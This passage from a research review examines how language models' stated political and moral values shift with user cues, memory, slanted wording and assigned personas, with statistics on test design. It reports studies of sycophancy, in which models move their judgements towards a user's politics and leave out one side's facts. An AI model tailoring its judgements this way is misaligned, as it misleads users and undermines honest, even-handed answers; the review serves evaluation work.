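where $p_L$ and $p_C$ are the shares of liberal and conservative users who get the liberal answer. If these are 80 and 60 per cent, the match rate is 60 per cent. That looks close to chance, but the two groups are getting answers 20 points apart.

### Opinion and identity

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the first two kinds of cue separately. They gave 13 models 450 short news items, each with some evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning reading, and asked for an opinion of up to 200 words. In the identity condition, the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. In the opinion condition,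 the prompt instead included a first-person argument for one side, with no information about its author. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

All 13 models moved towards the politics of the user's group. The gap between answers for right-wing and left-wing users was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 14.4 for GLM-4.7, but 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. The pattern across models was almost reversed for the user's opinions. Llama had the largest gap, at 10.3 points, and Mistral's 8.3 was the next largest that Fu and colleagues single out. Kimi moved 5.2 points away from the user's opinion.

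Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of susceptibility was −0.76. With so few models, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from roughly −0.9 to −0.3, but all of it is negative, which is hard to reconcile with sycophancy being a single trait that some models have more of than others. A test that used only stated opinions would make Kimi look resistant.

The prompts may partly explain the negative correlation. The identity text described the group's politics as well as its demographics, so the models had little to infer, and it came with a statement that the analysis was for this user. The opinion appeared next to the news item, and the model had to provide "analysis and commentary". One reasonable way to comment on a one-sided opinion is to supply the other side, which might explain Kimi's result. Fu and colleagues swapped the places of the two cues in two models,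 and both cues still had an effect. Placement therefore can't be the only cause, but a test on two models isn't enough to tell whether the ranking of all 13 would stay the same after the swap.

When the user gave both cues, the models' answers shifted less than the sum of the two separate shifts. The average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. In the sum introduced at the start, the user-cue term $P$ therefore needs an interaction between identity and opinion. When the two cues conflicted, identity sometimes had the larger effect. If a user from the group called Committed Conservatives argued for a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b still moved about 7 points to the right. The judging models agreed less about answers to prompts with both cues, so these figures are less certain than those for a single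 cue.

### A stated ideology in 21 models

In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested a shorter cue on more models. They wrote 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics with the help of language models, and kept only pairs that three other models had unanimously sorted into left and right. Twenty-one models rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), in Portuguese. The system prompt was either empty or contained one sentence saying that the user identified with the political left or right.

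If $\bar R_i$ and $\bar L_i$ are a model's average ratings of the right-wing and left-wing statements in pair $i$, its position is

$$\text{IPI} = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\bar R_i - \bar L_i),$$

which runs from −4 (left) to +4 (right). A habit of agreeing cancels out of this score, as it does with the paired opposites of Faulborn and colleagues. To measure how far a model moves, Soares and colleagues add up the sizes of its shifts for left-wing and right-wing users, and call the result the chameleon index.

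Every model's answers moved towards the user's views. Without a cue about those views, all the models except Grok 4.1 Fast leaned left on this scale, and most of those crossed to the right for a right-wing user. The models differed much more in how far they moved than in where they started, and their size did not predict how far they moved.

The chameleon index treats every model whose answers stay the same as resistant, including models whose answers depend little on the text they are given. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the lowest scores, but it agreed with more than 90 per cent of the statements whoever the user was. Since half of the statements contradict the other half, it can't have had firm political views on most of them. DeepSeek V3.2 also moved relatively little. Checking whether a model rejects at least one statement in most contradictory pairs would help show whether a low score reflects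 stable views.

The cue was the entire system prompt, which probably made it unusually prominent. The models may also have treated a message about the user's politics as a request to take those politics into account. Temperature hardly affected the results, so chance variation between runs does not plausibly explain the shifts.

A model may respond to who it assumes is asking, even when the prompt doesn't say. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models the 62 Political Compass items and two sets of Pew Research Center survey questions, one with 25 items and the other with 1,540. They changed only the description of the person asking. Describing that person as a conservative Republican changed the answers substantially.

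They suggest that ordinary tests capture a similar adjustment, because a political questionnaire with no introduction may look as if it comes from a researcher. If so, the score without a cue already includes some adjustment to the asker. A large shift when the user claims to be a Republican makes this plausible, but it doesn't by itself show what kind of asker, if any, the model infers from the questions alone.

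### Slanted wording and slanted premises

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues deliberately used wording that one side of a debate prefers, unlike the paraphrases in earlier sections, which were meant to be politically neutral. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In matched pairs of questions, they swapped terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers moved toward the side whose wording was used, with an average difference of 0.74 points between the two versions on a five-point scale.

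Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed models. However, GPT-6 Luna reached 20.9 per cent on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed below 1 per cent. The effect was over a point for Gaza and gun control but only 0.28 points for immigration.

These terms don't mean exactly the same thing, so a respondent might have good reason to answer differently when a question calls people "illegal". But the wording also suggests what the user thinks. The experiment doesn't show how much of the shift comes from the terms' meanings and how much from what they suggest about the user.

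A second experiment slanted the premise of the questions. One version of a question on immigration might mention pressure on public services, and another the contribution of migrants to economic growth. The average difference was 1.14 points. This figure is harder to interpret, at least in the multiple-choice format, where the models rated two statements and the researchers reversed the score for one of them. A model that gives both statements a 4 out of 5 gets scores of 4 and 2, a difference of two points, even if its position is the same in both cases. It might tend to agree with any statement, or it might agree with both because migrants can both use public services and add to growth. This problem affects the matched terms less because the question stays the same.

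In their third experiment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography of the user before ordinary survey questions. The user's stated ideology again had a large effect. The gap between answers for liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Among the open models, it ranged from 0.83 for Command A to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had very little effect. The large identity effects that Fu and colleagues found are therefore probably effects of political identity, and do not show that a model will adjust as much to someone's age or race.

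Refusals complicate these comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9 per cent of the prompts with biographies. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues dropped Gemini from this experiment because it gave usable answers to only 59 per cent, and it more often failed to answer when the user was conservative. The ideology effects in the other models persisted when the researchers compared only questions that a model had answered under every ideology.

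### Arguments are not just cues

A model that changes its answer because the user gave a good reason for an opinion is not necessarily being sycophantic. That depends on whether the same argument would have the same effect if it came from someone else, which most tests don't check.

In *PReSS*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) measured how stable models' stances are when the models are shown arguments. They gave 12 models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass, each presented alone, with a supporting argument, and with an opposing one. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions meant to compel agreement. The researchers called a stance stable if the model kept it and unstable if the model reversed it.

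For the models that leaned left overall, 37.5 per cent of stances were on the left and stable, 34.9 per cent on the left and unstable, 10.5 per cent on the right and stable, and 17.1 per cent on the right and unstable. About half of all stances could therefore be reversed, and a model's overall leaning was a poor guide to which ones. The unstable stances were also easier to change by instructing or retraining the model. They tended to be those on which the model gave answers with different meanings when asked repeatedly.

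Some of this instability may have little to do with the arguments. The opposing version first negates the original statement, so a model that agrees with whatever it reads will reverse its stance even if it ignores the argument. A rhetorical question also suggests the asker's own view. *PReSS* is good evidence that many stances are easy to change, but weaker evidence that models respond to reasons. Adding a neutral attribution, such as "a newspaper made this argument", would help separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the user's apparent agreement with it.

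### Memory in real accounts

ChatGPT's memory stores details that a user has provided and also draws on past chats, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), which cites OpenAI's documentation. Users can separately write custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. OpenAI's help pages don't explain how ChatGPT chooses what to use from past chats, so outside researchers can't easily reproduce a real user's memory.

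Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy instead tested people's own accounts. According to their preliminary results on the CITP Blog, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five American states with close Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent the same questions from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

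Asking twice under each setting shows how much the answers differ by chance. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers under the same setting did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The difference includes changes in any direction.

Memory moved the model's answers towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Answers to Democrats moved 0.11 towards the Democratic side, and answers to Republicans moved 0.08 towards the Republican side, though the second shift was too small to distinguish clearly from chance. Memory moved an answer at least one point closer to the user's party 19 per cent of the time and at least one point further away 14 per cent of the time, so the direction is hard to predict for an individual user.

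ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Memory did not noticeably change the political leaning of its sources or its tone towards the candidates. It did change how often the Republican candidate was named first, which can be measured without AI judges. For Democratic users, memory reduced the share of answers that did this from 56 to 48 per cent. For Republican users, the share also fell, from 59 to 56 per cent. Sycophancy would have raised it, but the fall may be chance.

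CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes a repeat with 167 users, run about a week after the election, that found a similar shift of 0.08 standard deviations. The repeat's p-value was 0.07, while the first result's was just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The two estimates are so close that this difference in p-values means very little. Together they are better evidence of a small shift than either is alone, but the researchers warn that their numbers may still change.

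In the repeat, participants asked whom they should have voted for, and ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, 17 with memory on and 17 with it off. Personalization therefore doesn't appear to explain the increase from 2 answers to 34. The campaign had ended and the question was now in the past tense, and either change could have caused the increase.

### Why the field effect is so much smaller

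The studies use different scales, which makes them hard to compare, but dividing each gap by the full width of its scale allows a rough comparison. In the Princeton audit, 0.12 standard deviations is about 0.1 points, so the gap of 0.19 standard deviations between Democrats and Republicans is about 0.16 points on a scale six points wide.

| Study | User cue | Gap between right-wing and left-wing users | Share of scale |
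|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Description of political group | 4.0 to 15.8 points | 20 to 79% |
| Fu and colleagues | Stated opinion | −5.2 to 10.3 points | −26 to 52% |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Stated ideology | 0.61 to 1.48 points | 15 to 37% |
| CITP Blog | Memory of earlier chats | About 0.16 points | About 3% |

Many of the Princeton users may have given ChatGPT few clues about their politics, which may partly explain the difference. When they asked what it could tell about them from past conversations, 41 per cent got an answer that mentioned politics, elections or government. If the whole shift came from that 41 per cent, the gap among them would be about 0.46 standard deviations, or 6 per cent of the scale. That is still less than half the smallest gap for a stated ideology, so missing clues probably aren't the whole explanation. However, a chat about politics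 doesn't always reveal which side someone is on, and ChatGPT's account of its memory may be incomplete.

The questions also differed, since many of the Princeton ones asked for facts, such as what had happened at a rally, while the laboratory studies asked for an opinion or a rating. ChatGPT can search the web and follows OpenAI's instructions for the product, and neither applies when researchers query a model directly. The choice of model may matter too, since the two commercial models in the biography experiment had the smallest gaps.

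The audit may also miss part of the effect of personalization, because users aren't anonymous even with memory off: a chatbot can often still see their full name and approximate location. The available designs can't show how much of the difference each of these causes explains. Adding an explicit statement such as "I am a Republican" to the same questions in the same accounts would at least show how much depends on the strength of the cue.

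### When the drift averages out

Suppose a model scores 60 without a user cue, on a scale where 100 is furthest left, and moves 10 points towards each user. Left-wing users get answers that average 70, and right-wing users get answers that average 50. If a share $q$ of the users is on the left and the rest are on the right, the expected score is

$$60 + 10q - 10(1-q) = 60 + 10(2q-1).$$

| Left-wing users | Expected score | Difference from 60 |
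|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 0 |
| 80% | 66 | +6 |
| 100% | 70 | +10 |

A drift of this size is realistic for an explicit cue. The 20-point gap is a fifth of the scale, about the same as Command A's in the biography experiment. As with response bias, asking more questions doesn't reduce the error, so a thousand questions from left-wing users would give a very precise estimate of 70.

Drift can also reverse which of two models is further left. A second model might score 63 without a cue and move only 2 points towards each user. In a balanced sample, it would score 63 and the first model 60. If 80 per cent of the users were on the left, it would score 64.2 and the first model 66.

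Even a balanced sample removes the error only if the model moves equally far in both directions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that slanted terms and premises moved answers 0.74 points from the baseline in the broadly liberal direction, but only 0.23 in the other. An equal mix of the two would shift the average about a quarter of a point in the broadly liberal direction. In the Brazilian study, by contrast, most models moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. Reporting the scores for each group of users, along with the score without a cue, keeps such differences visible.

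Researchers can also collect a one-sided sample by accident if they test a chatbot from a personal account with memory on, because all the answers are then given to one user. Soares and colleagues avoided this by sending each question as a separate request with no history. Based on the Princeton figures, memory would add an average error of only about 1 per cent of the scale, so question wording and any description of the user are probably bigger risks.

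### A different judgement or a different presentation

A model can adapt its answer to the reader without changing the values the answer expresses. A doctor might explain the same recommendation differently to a nervous patient and to a colleague. In ABC Color's *Chatbots políticos* (2026), Zanoni Dias, one of the researchers behind the Brazilian study, distinguishes adapting how an answer is communicated from changing the judgement it contains.

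A model's tone can change without a change in the views it expresses. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that models use more deferential and agreeable language when they have access to memories of the user, although its prompt also told them to act as the user's friend. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues had British participants talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. In two of the conditions, the model had to maintain an assigned position. It was still accommodating in nearly all the conversations, and participants' opinions moved towards the assigned position on average. A model can thus flatter someone while arguing for a view that the person doesn't share. Frantzi and colleagues also found no link between sycophancy and changes in people's opinions, but a link would have been hard to detect because so few conversations were free of sycophancy.

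The Princeton results fit a change of emphasis better than a change of tone. ChatGPT almost never endorsed anyone, and it described the candidates just as positively or negatively with memory as without, yet the slant of its answers shifted. Emphasis can still matter a great deal to a reader. Fu and colleagues had their judges check for several kinds of bias, adapted from a framework that OpenAI published in 2025 for evaluating political bias. Two of them became much more common when the prompt contained a user cue:

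| User cue | Treats one position as the only defensible one | Leaves out one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Leaving out one side's facts to suit the user changes an answer's content as well as its tone, and can lead a reader to a verdict without stating one. Whether such tailoring is a fault depends on the question. *PersistBench* (2026) counts the influence of remembered beliefs as sycophancy only where the answer should be neutral, factual and independent of the user's views. By that standard, using a remembered opinion in an account of a rally would be a fault, but using someone's stated priorities to compare candidates might not be.

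In the Brazilian study, the models could only choose a level of agreement, so a change of presentation can't explain their ratings. They often switched the side they agreed with, and they chose "strongly disagree" much more often when the prompt included the user's politics. By the behavioural definition used here, that is a change of stance. The model may not have adopted new values, since it may have treated the description of the user as a request to answer from that point of view. But a user who made no such request would still get a different political judgement than someone on the other side would.

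## Personas assigned to the model, and long conversations

A description of the user can affect a model's answers indirectly, but an assigned persona is an instruction to change them. A model told to be a village priest is following that instruction when it gives the priest's answers instead of its usual ones, so the shift is weak evidence of its own values.

Assigning a persona shifts a model's answers by a large amount compared with the noise between runs. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times per item. On a scale from 0 to 5, the standard deviation of an item's average rating across personas was typically 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model. Repeated answers by the same persona had a standard deviation of about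 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for the noisiest models, though the low temperature of 0.1 reduced this noise. The experiment shows that models can take on a persona, but because every question started a new conversation, it doesn't show whether they can keep it up once the conversation moves on to something else.

### Two measures of a persona's stability

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, ran what they describe as the first study of value stability in language models. They told 21 models to play each of 60 characters from Tolkien's Middle-earth and each of 50 famous people, such as Nelson Mandela and Elvis Presley. A second copy of the model, playing a human user, opened a conversation on one of five topics (a grammar correction, a joke, a poem, the Battle of Hastings or a game of chess). After three more messages, the model answered one item from the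 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. It answered each item in a separate copy of that conversation, so no answer could influence the next. Since the topics have little to do with values, a persona should score about the same after all of them.

Let $x_{pvc}$ be the score of persona $p$ on value $v$ after a conversation on topic $c$. The study uses two measures from psychology:

- Rank-order stability asks whether the personas keep their order on one value. It is the correlation across personas between $x_{pvc}$ and $x_{pvc'}$ for two topics $c$ and $c'$, averaged over all pairs of topics and all ten values.
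- Ipsative stability asks whether one persona keeps its own ordering of the ten values. It is the correlation across values between the same two scores, averaged over all pairs of topics.

Rank-order stability rises if Gandalf is more benevolent than Sauron after both the chess game and the joke, while Gandalf's ipsative stability rises if he puts benevolence above power both times. A model that gave all 60 characters the same profile, with small random differences, would have an ipsative stability near 1 but a rank-order stability near 0.

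Mixtral 8x7B Instruct had the highest rank-order stability with the Tolkien characters, at 0.43. The best Mistral model reached 0.28, Qwen 72B 0.24 and the better of two GPT-3.5 versions 0.20, while the Llama 2 and Phi families scored lower. With famous people, Mixtral scored 0.50 and Qwen 72B 0.46.

Without a persona, only ipsative stability applies, and some models scored much higher on it. Mixtral reached 0.84, Qwen 72B 0.73 and the largest Llama 2 chat model 0.47. Response bias may explain part of these scores. Each run kept the same shuffled order of answer options for all five topics, so if the order differed between items, a model that favored certain letters would produce the same profile on every topic.

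Kovač and colleagues compared the models with people in two long-term studies. People's rank-order stability was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Every model playing personas fell below both figures, even though the people were measured two or eight years apart and the models had only exchanged a few messages about chess or grammar. The best models without a persona matched people's ipsative stability (0.66 and 0.59), but for the same reason, this doesn't show that their values are as stable as a person's.

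### How a persona fades

Kovač and colleagues also tested longer conversations, but only with Mixtral playing the Tolkien characters. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43, with hardly any decline after message 35. Ipsative stability did not fall. Each character still had a consistent ordering of values, but the orderings had become more similar to each other and to the one Mixtral gives with no persona and no conversation.

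The drop in the correlation makes the fading look more complete than it may be. Suppose a character's score is the model's default, plus a fraction $s$ of the character's original distance from that default, plus noise from the topic. If the original distances have variance $\sigma_P^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_N^2$, the correlation between two topics is

$$r = \frac{s^2\sigma_P^2}{s^2\sigma_P^2+\sigma_N^2}.$$

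If $s = 1$ at the start and the noise stays constant, a fall from 0.42 to 0.16 gives $s \approx 0.51$, so the characters would have kept about half their distance from the default. They may have kept more, because longer conversations on different topics also changed the characters' order in different ways, which adds noise.

The same caution applies to the donation task, in which each character decides how many of ten silver coins to give a beggar. In the most stable models, characters with higher scores for universalism and benevolence gave more, and those with higher scores for power and achievement gave less, but the correlations stayed below 0.3. Unstable measures can't correlate strongly with each other. Mixtral's stability was 0.43 for values and 0.31 for donations, which limits the correlation to roughly $\sqrt{0.43 \times 0.31} \approx 0.37$ even if values determined donations perfectly.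 This limit is approximate, partly because the researchers compared values and donations after the same topic, which may have shifted both. But the weak correlations could come largely from unstable personas, so they are poor evidence that the characters' actions contradict their stated values.

### Newer models across topics

Some newer models keep personas much more consistent across topics. The *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, run by the Flowers Team, the group behind the original study, repeats the test with 50 new personas, more varied topics and longer openings taken from Reddit posts. Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ 32B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B all have a rank-order stability of about 0.81. Mixtral, the best model in the original study, scores 0.28 on this version, so an easier test doesn't explain the improvement. Newer and larger models aren't always more stable. Phi-4 scores 0.10 and Llama 4 Scout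 0.50, and the largest Qwen3 model scores 0.68, slightly below the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

A stable order doesn't show that the scores measure Schwartz's ten values. The Flowers Team also checked whether the answers group together as his theory predicts, using an index on which 0.90 counts as acceptable. The best model scored 0.85 and no other exceeded 0.78. Even a good fit wouldn't show that the persona resembles the people it stands for, which *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) calls representational validity.

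Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had a high, medium or low position on the traditional–secular and survival–self-expression dimensions, and discussed topics such as retirement ages with other personas. More than half failed to express their assigned values at the start of the discussion, while only 2 to 7 per cent drifted later. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the three models tested, so the failure isn't confined to small open models.

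Personas with moderate values tended to end up as traditional and survival-oriented, although models without a persona usually fall in the self-expression half of the map, so the errors did not simply follow the models' usual leanings. Removing demographic details made some models express the assigned values more faithfully, which suggests that they were partly reproducing a stereotype of the person's background. The low drift rate is hard to compare with Mixtral's decline because the software wrote a separate prompt for every turn and kept a summary of earlier discussions, which may have reinforced the persona. A model that never expressed the assigned values also has less room to drift away from them.

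### Newer models over long conversations

The leaderboard does not vary the length of a conversation, but *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) does. It compares models with no persona, with a persona at the start of a conversation, and with a persona after many turns. The researchers had seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters such as HAL 9000 in conversations of over 100 exchanges. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked their test questions there. The questions covered personality, not values.

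As the conversations went on, the models' answers matched the character's personality less and the answers they gave without a persona more. The persona faded more when the user wanted practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character about itself. It faded less in larger models, but it faded even in the largest. Every conversation fitted within the amount of text the models can take in, so the persona text had not been cut off. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the influence of that text. Few users will see the full effect, because these conversations were longer than 99.99 per cent of those in a large collection of real chats.

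An evaluator's method can affect whether they detect the fading. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models current in late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The personas had strong, moderate or weak ADHD symptoms, and a fourth condition had no persona. During an 18-turn conversation, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire three times, and other models rated its side of the conversation on the same 0-to-36 scale.

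Between turns 6 and 18, the models' own answers with the strong persona changed by only 0.2 points, while the raters' scores fell by 3.5. With the moderate persona, the models' answers did not change and the raters' scores fell by 2.4. With no persona, the raters' scores rose by 0.4. The raters' scores for the strong persona fell most for GPT-5.1, by 5.5 points, and least for Claude, by 1.6. These figures probably understate how much the personas faded, because the raters saw the whole conversation up to each point. If they weighed all turns equally, a drop of 3.5 means that turns 7 to 18 scored about 5 points below the first six. However, some of the drop may come from a change of subject, since a character who has already described a chaotic working day has less reason to mention it again.

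The questionnaire answers may have stayed constant because the persona text described the symptoms that the questionnaire asked about, so the model could take its answers from the prompt. Kovač and colleagues gave the model little more than a character's name, so it had to work out the character's values each time. The effect of an explicit instruction doesn't always last either. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), the model was told only at the first turn how strongly to favour or oppose a value such as benevolence, and it then answered 100 questionnaire items in a row. Its answers gradually drifted back towards neutral, slightly faster when it had been told to oppose the value than to favour it.

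Averaging over a whole conversation can hide this kind of fading. *Model vs. User* (2026) gave an assistant one of two opposing values, self-direction or security, and gave a simulated user the other. The assistant's assigned value prevailed on average in all three models tested, but in two of them it was strong only early on and had weakened well before the end.

Fading is a particular problem for researchers who use personas to simulate a population, because the simulated people grow more alike as they talk. Mixing several models may restore little of the variety. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents and found that the models' default profiles cluster much more tightly than people's.

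### Drift without a persona

The default that personas return to is not completely fixed. In *Model vs. User*, the assistant expressed its values most strongly in the first turn and more mildly later, even when nobody had steered it.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a similar drift inside the model. They recorded the activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text) of three open models while the models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while they answered as themselves. The difference between the two average activations is a direction the researchers call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character.

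They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with no assigned persona. The models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever of three other models played the user. The user's latest message predicted a reply's position well, accounting for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation, but predicted poorly how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The current topic therefore seems to matter more than the number of turns, although earlier turns influence what the user says next.

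Models further from the default on this axis were more likely to comply with harmful requests, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), and the role mattered too. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A model's position on the axis is therefore not a measure of its values. The study still gives evaluators a reason not to treat a single score, taken without a persona at the start of a conversation, as the baseline for every later turn.

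### What to record

Someone repeating a persona test needs more than the character's name and the final score:

- **The prompt.** This means the exact system prompt and persona text, and whether the text appears once or again at every turn. In the ADHD study, the moderate persona rated itself 21.1 when the prompt described it in sentences and 15.1 when the prompt gave the same traits as numerical ratings.
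- **The length, with its unit.** Kovač and colleagues count messages from either side, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues count exchanges of two messages, so 43 messages in the first study are only about 22 exchanges in the second.
- **The conversation.** The topic and opening message are the minimum. If another model plays the user, its name, version and instructions matter as well, and the full transcript is better still.
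- **The questioning.** The record should state when the questions came, in what order the options appeared, and whether earlier answers stayed in the conversation. *VALUEFLOW* asked its questions in sequence, so each answer could affect the next, which Kovač and colleagues avoided.
- **The model.** Its exact version and temperature belong here, along with any memory or summary carried over from earlier conversations.

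Summary figures can understate the effect of the prompt format. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attribute less than 1 per cent of the variation in scores to the format and over 90 per cent of the variation in self-ratings to the persona. But numerical ratings lowered the moderate persona's score and raised the strong one's. The study's statistical model has no term for this interaction, so most of the difference counts as residual noise. The persona's share is large partly because the researchers chose widely different personas.

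The most useful addition is a control run in which the model receives the same user messages without a persona and answers the same questions at the same turns. If the score with the persona moves towards the control score, the persona is fading. If both scores move together, the conversation is changing the model's answers regardless of persona.

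## How many questions are needed

Even when the prompt, persona and conversation length are fixed, a value score is an estimate from a limited set of questions. The number of questions needed depends on the claim. Estimating a model's average to within a point or two takes thousands of questions, while a few dozen can be enough to rank models whose scores differ widely.

### Estimating a share of choices

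Suppose every item offers a left-wing and a right-wing option, and let $p$ be the share of some large population of items on which the model picks the left one. A researcher draws $n$ items at random and scores each answer 1 for left and 0 for right. A single answer then has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the estimated share is

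$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95 per cent of such samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. The standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where the margin is $0.98/\sqrt{n}$:

| Items | 95% margin at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 2,401 | ±2 points |
| 9,604 | ±1 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items, which is why people think a value test needs thousands of questions. Fewer items are needed when the model picks one option much more often than the other. If it picks the left option 90 per cent of the time, 864 items are enough for a margin of two points. For graded answers, the standard deviation of the item scores replaces $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If that is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, 100 items give a margin of about six points.

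Many claims don't need this much precision. If a model's true rate of picking the left option is 65 per cent, a test with 85 items has an 80 per cent chance of showing that the model picks it more than half the time.

### What the items are a sample of

The formula assumes that the items are independent draws from a defined population, and few value tests meet this assumption. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) studied six models before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. It used all 97 propositions, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro", from three popular voting-advice questionnaires and added ten of its own.

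If the population is the propositions in those three questionnaires, the researchers asked about all of them, so the choice of issues causes no sampling error and a margin of ten points for 97 items would be far too wide. If the population is every policy question that a Swedish voter might ask a chatbot, the 97 are a non-random sample. The designers of voting-advice questionnaires look for issues that divide the parties, and a model may treat those differently from less divisive ones. The formula doesn't cover the error this causes, and adding more propositions from similar questionnaires wouldn't reduce it.

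The propositions also overlap. One would require proficiency in Swedish for citizenship, another would introduce a citizenship test, and a third would require both language and civic knowledge for citizenship. A model that supports one of these will probably support the others, so the three provide less information than three unrelated propositions would.

### Telling models apart

Ranking models is easier, because an item that draws left-wing answers from all of them doesn't change their order. The number of questions needed depends on how much the models differ in orientation, compared with how much each one departs from its own orientation on particular items.

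After subtracting each item's average over all models, write model $i$'s answer to item $j$ as $\theta_i + e_{ij}$, where $\theta_i$ has variance $\sigma_\theta^2$ across models and the departures $e_{ij}$ are independent with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The correlation between two items across models is then

$$\bar r = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Averaging $n$ items leaves the first variance as it is and divides the second by $n$. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models, is therefore

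$$R = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_e^2/n} = \frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which appeared earlier as the formula for Cronbach's alpha. Solving it for $n$ gives the number of items needed for a given reliability:

$$n = \frac{R\,(1-\bar r)}{\bar r\,(1-R)}.$$

| Average correlation between items | Items for reliability 0.8 | Items for reliability 0.9 |
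|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 76 | 171 |
| 0.01 | 396 | 891 |

Even with a reliability of 0.9, the ranking puts about one pair of models in ten in the wrong order, assuming orientations and errors are normally distributed.

The results of Didenko and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the correlation between items in a scenario test. The ceilings given earlier for agreement between roles, 0.80 on the emancipative axis and 0.56 on the secular one, come from rankings based on 28 scenarios each. If these ceilings are treated as reliabilities, the average correlation between items is about 0.12 on the emancipative axis and 0.04 on the secular one. The same calculation for themes, with 16 scenarios each, gives 0.12 and 0.05. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would then take about 65 scenarios on the emancipative axis and about 200 on the secular one. The test's 112 scenarios per axis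 would give reliabilities of roughly 0.94 and 0.84.

These estimates are approximate because they put rank correlations into a formula meant for ordinary ones. They also count any consistent difference between models as a difference in values, even a preference for the second option. The estimates depend on which models are compared, since similar models take more questions to rank, and five versions of one model differ less than twenty models from many developers. In the study by Huang and colleagues, any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more, so a ranking based on even 15,000 questions would mostly reflect differences too small to matter.

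### Why repeated runs are not new items

Asking each question 30 times multiplies the number of answers by 30, but the new answers are about the same items. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two answers to the same item, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one answer. The variance of the average of $m$ answers to an item is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

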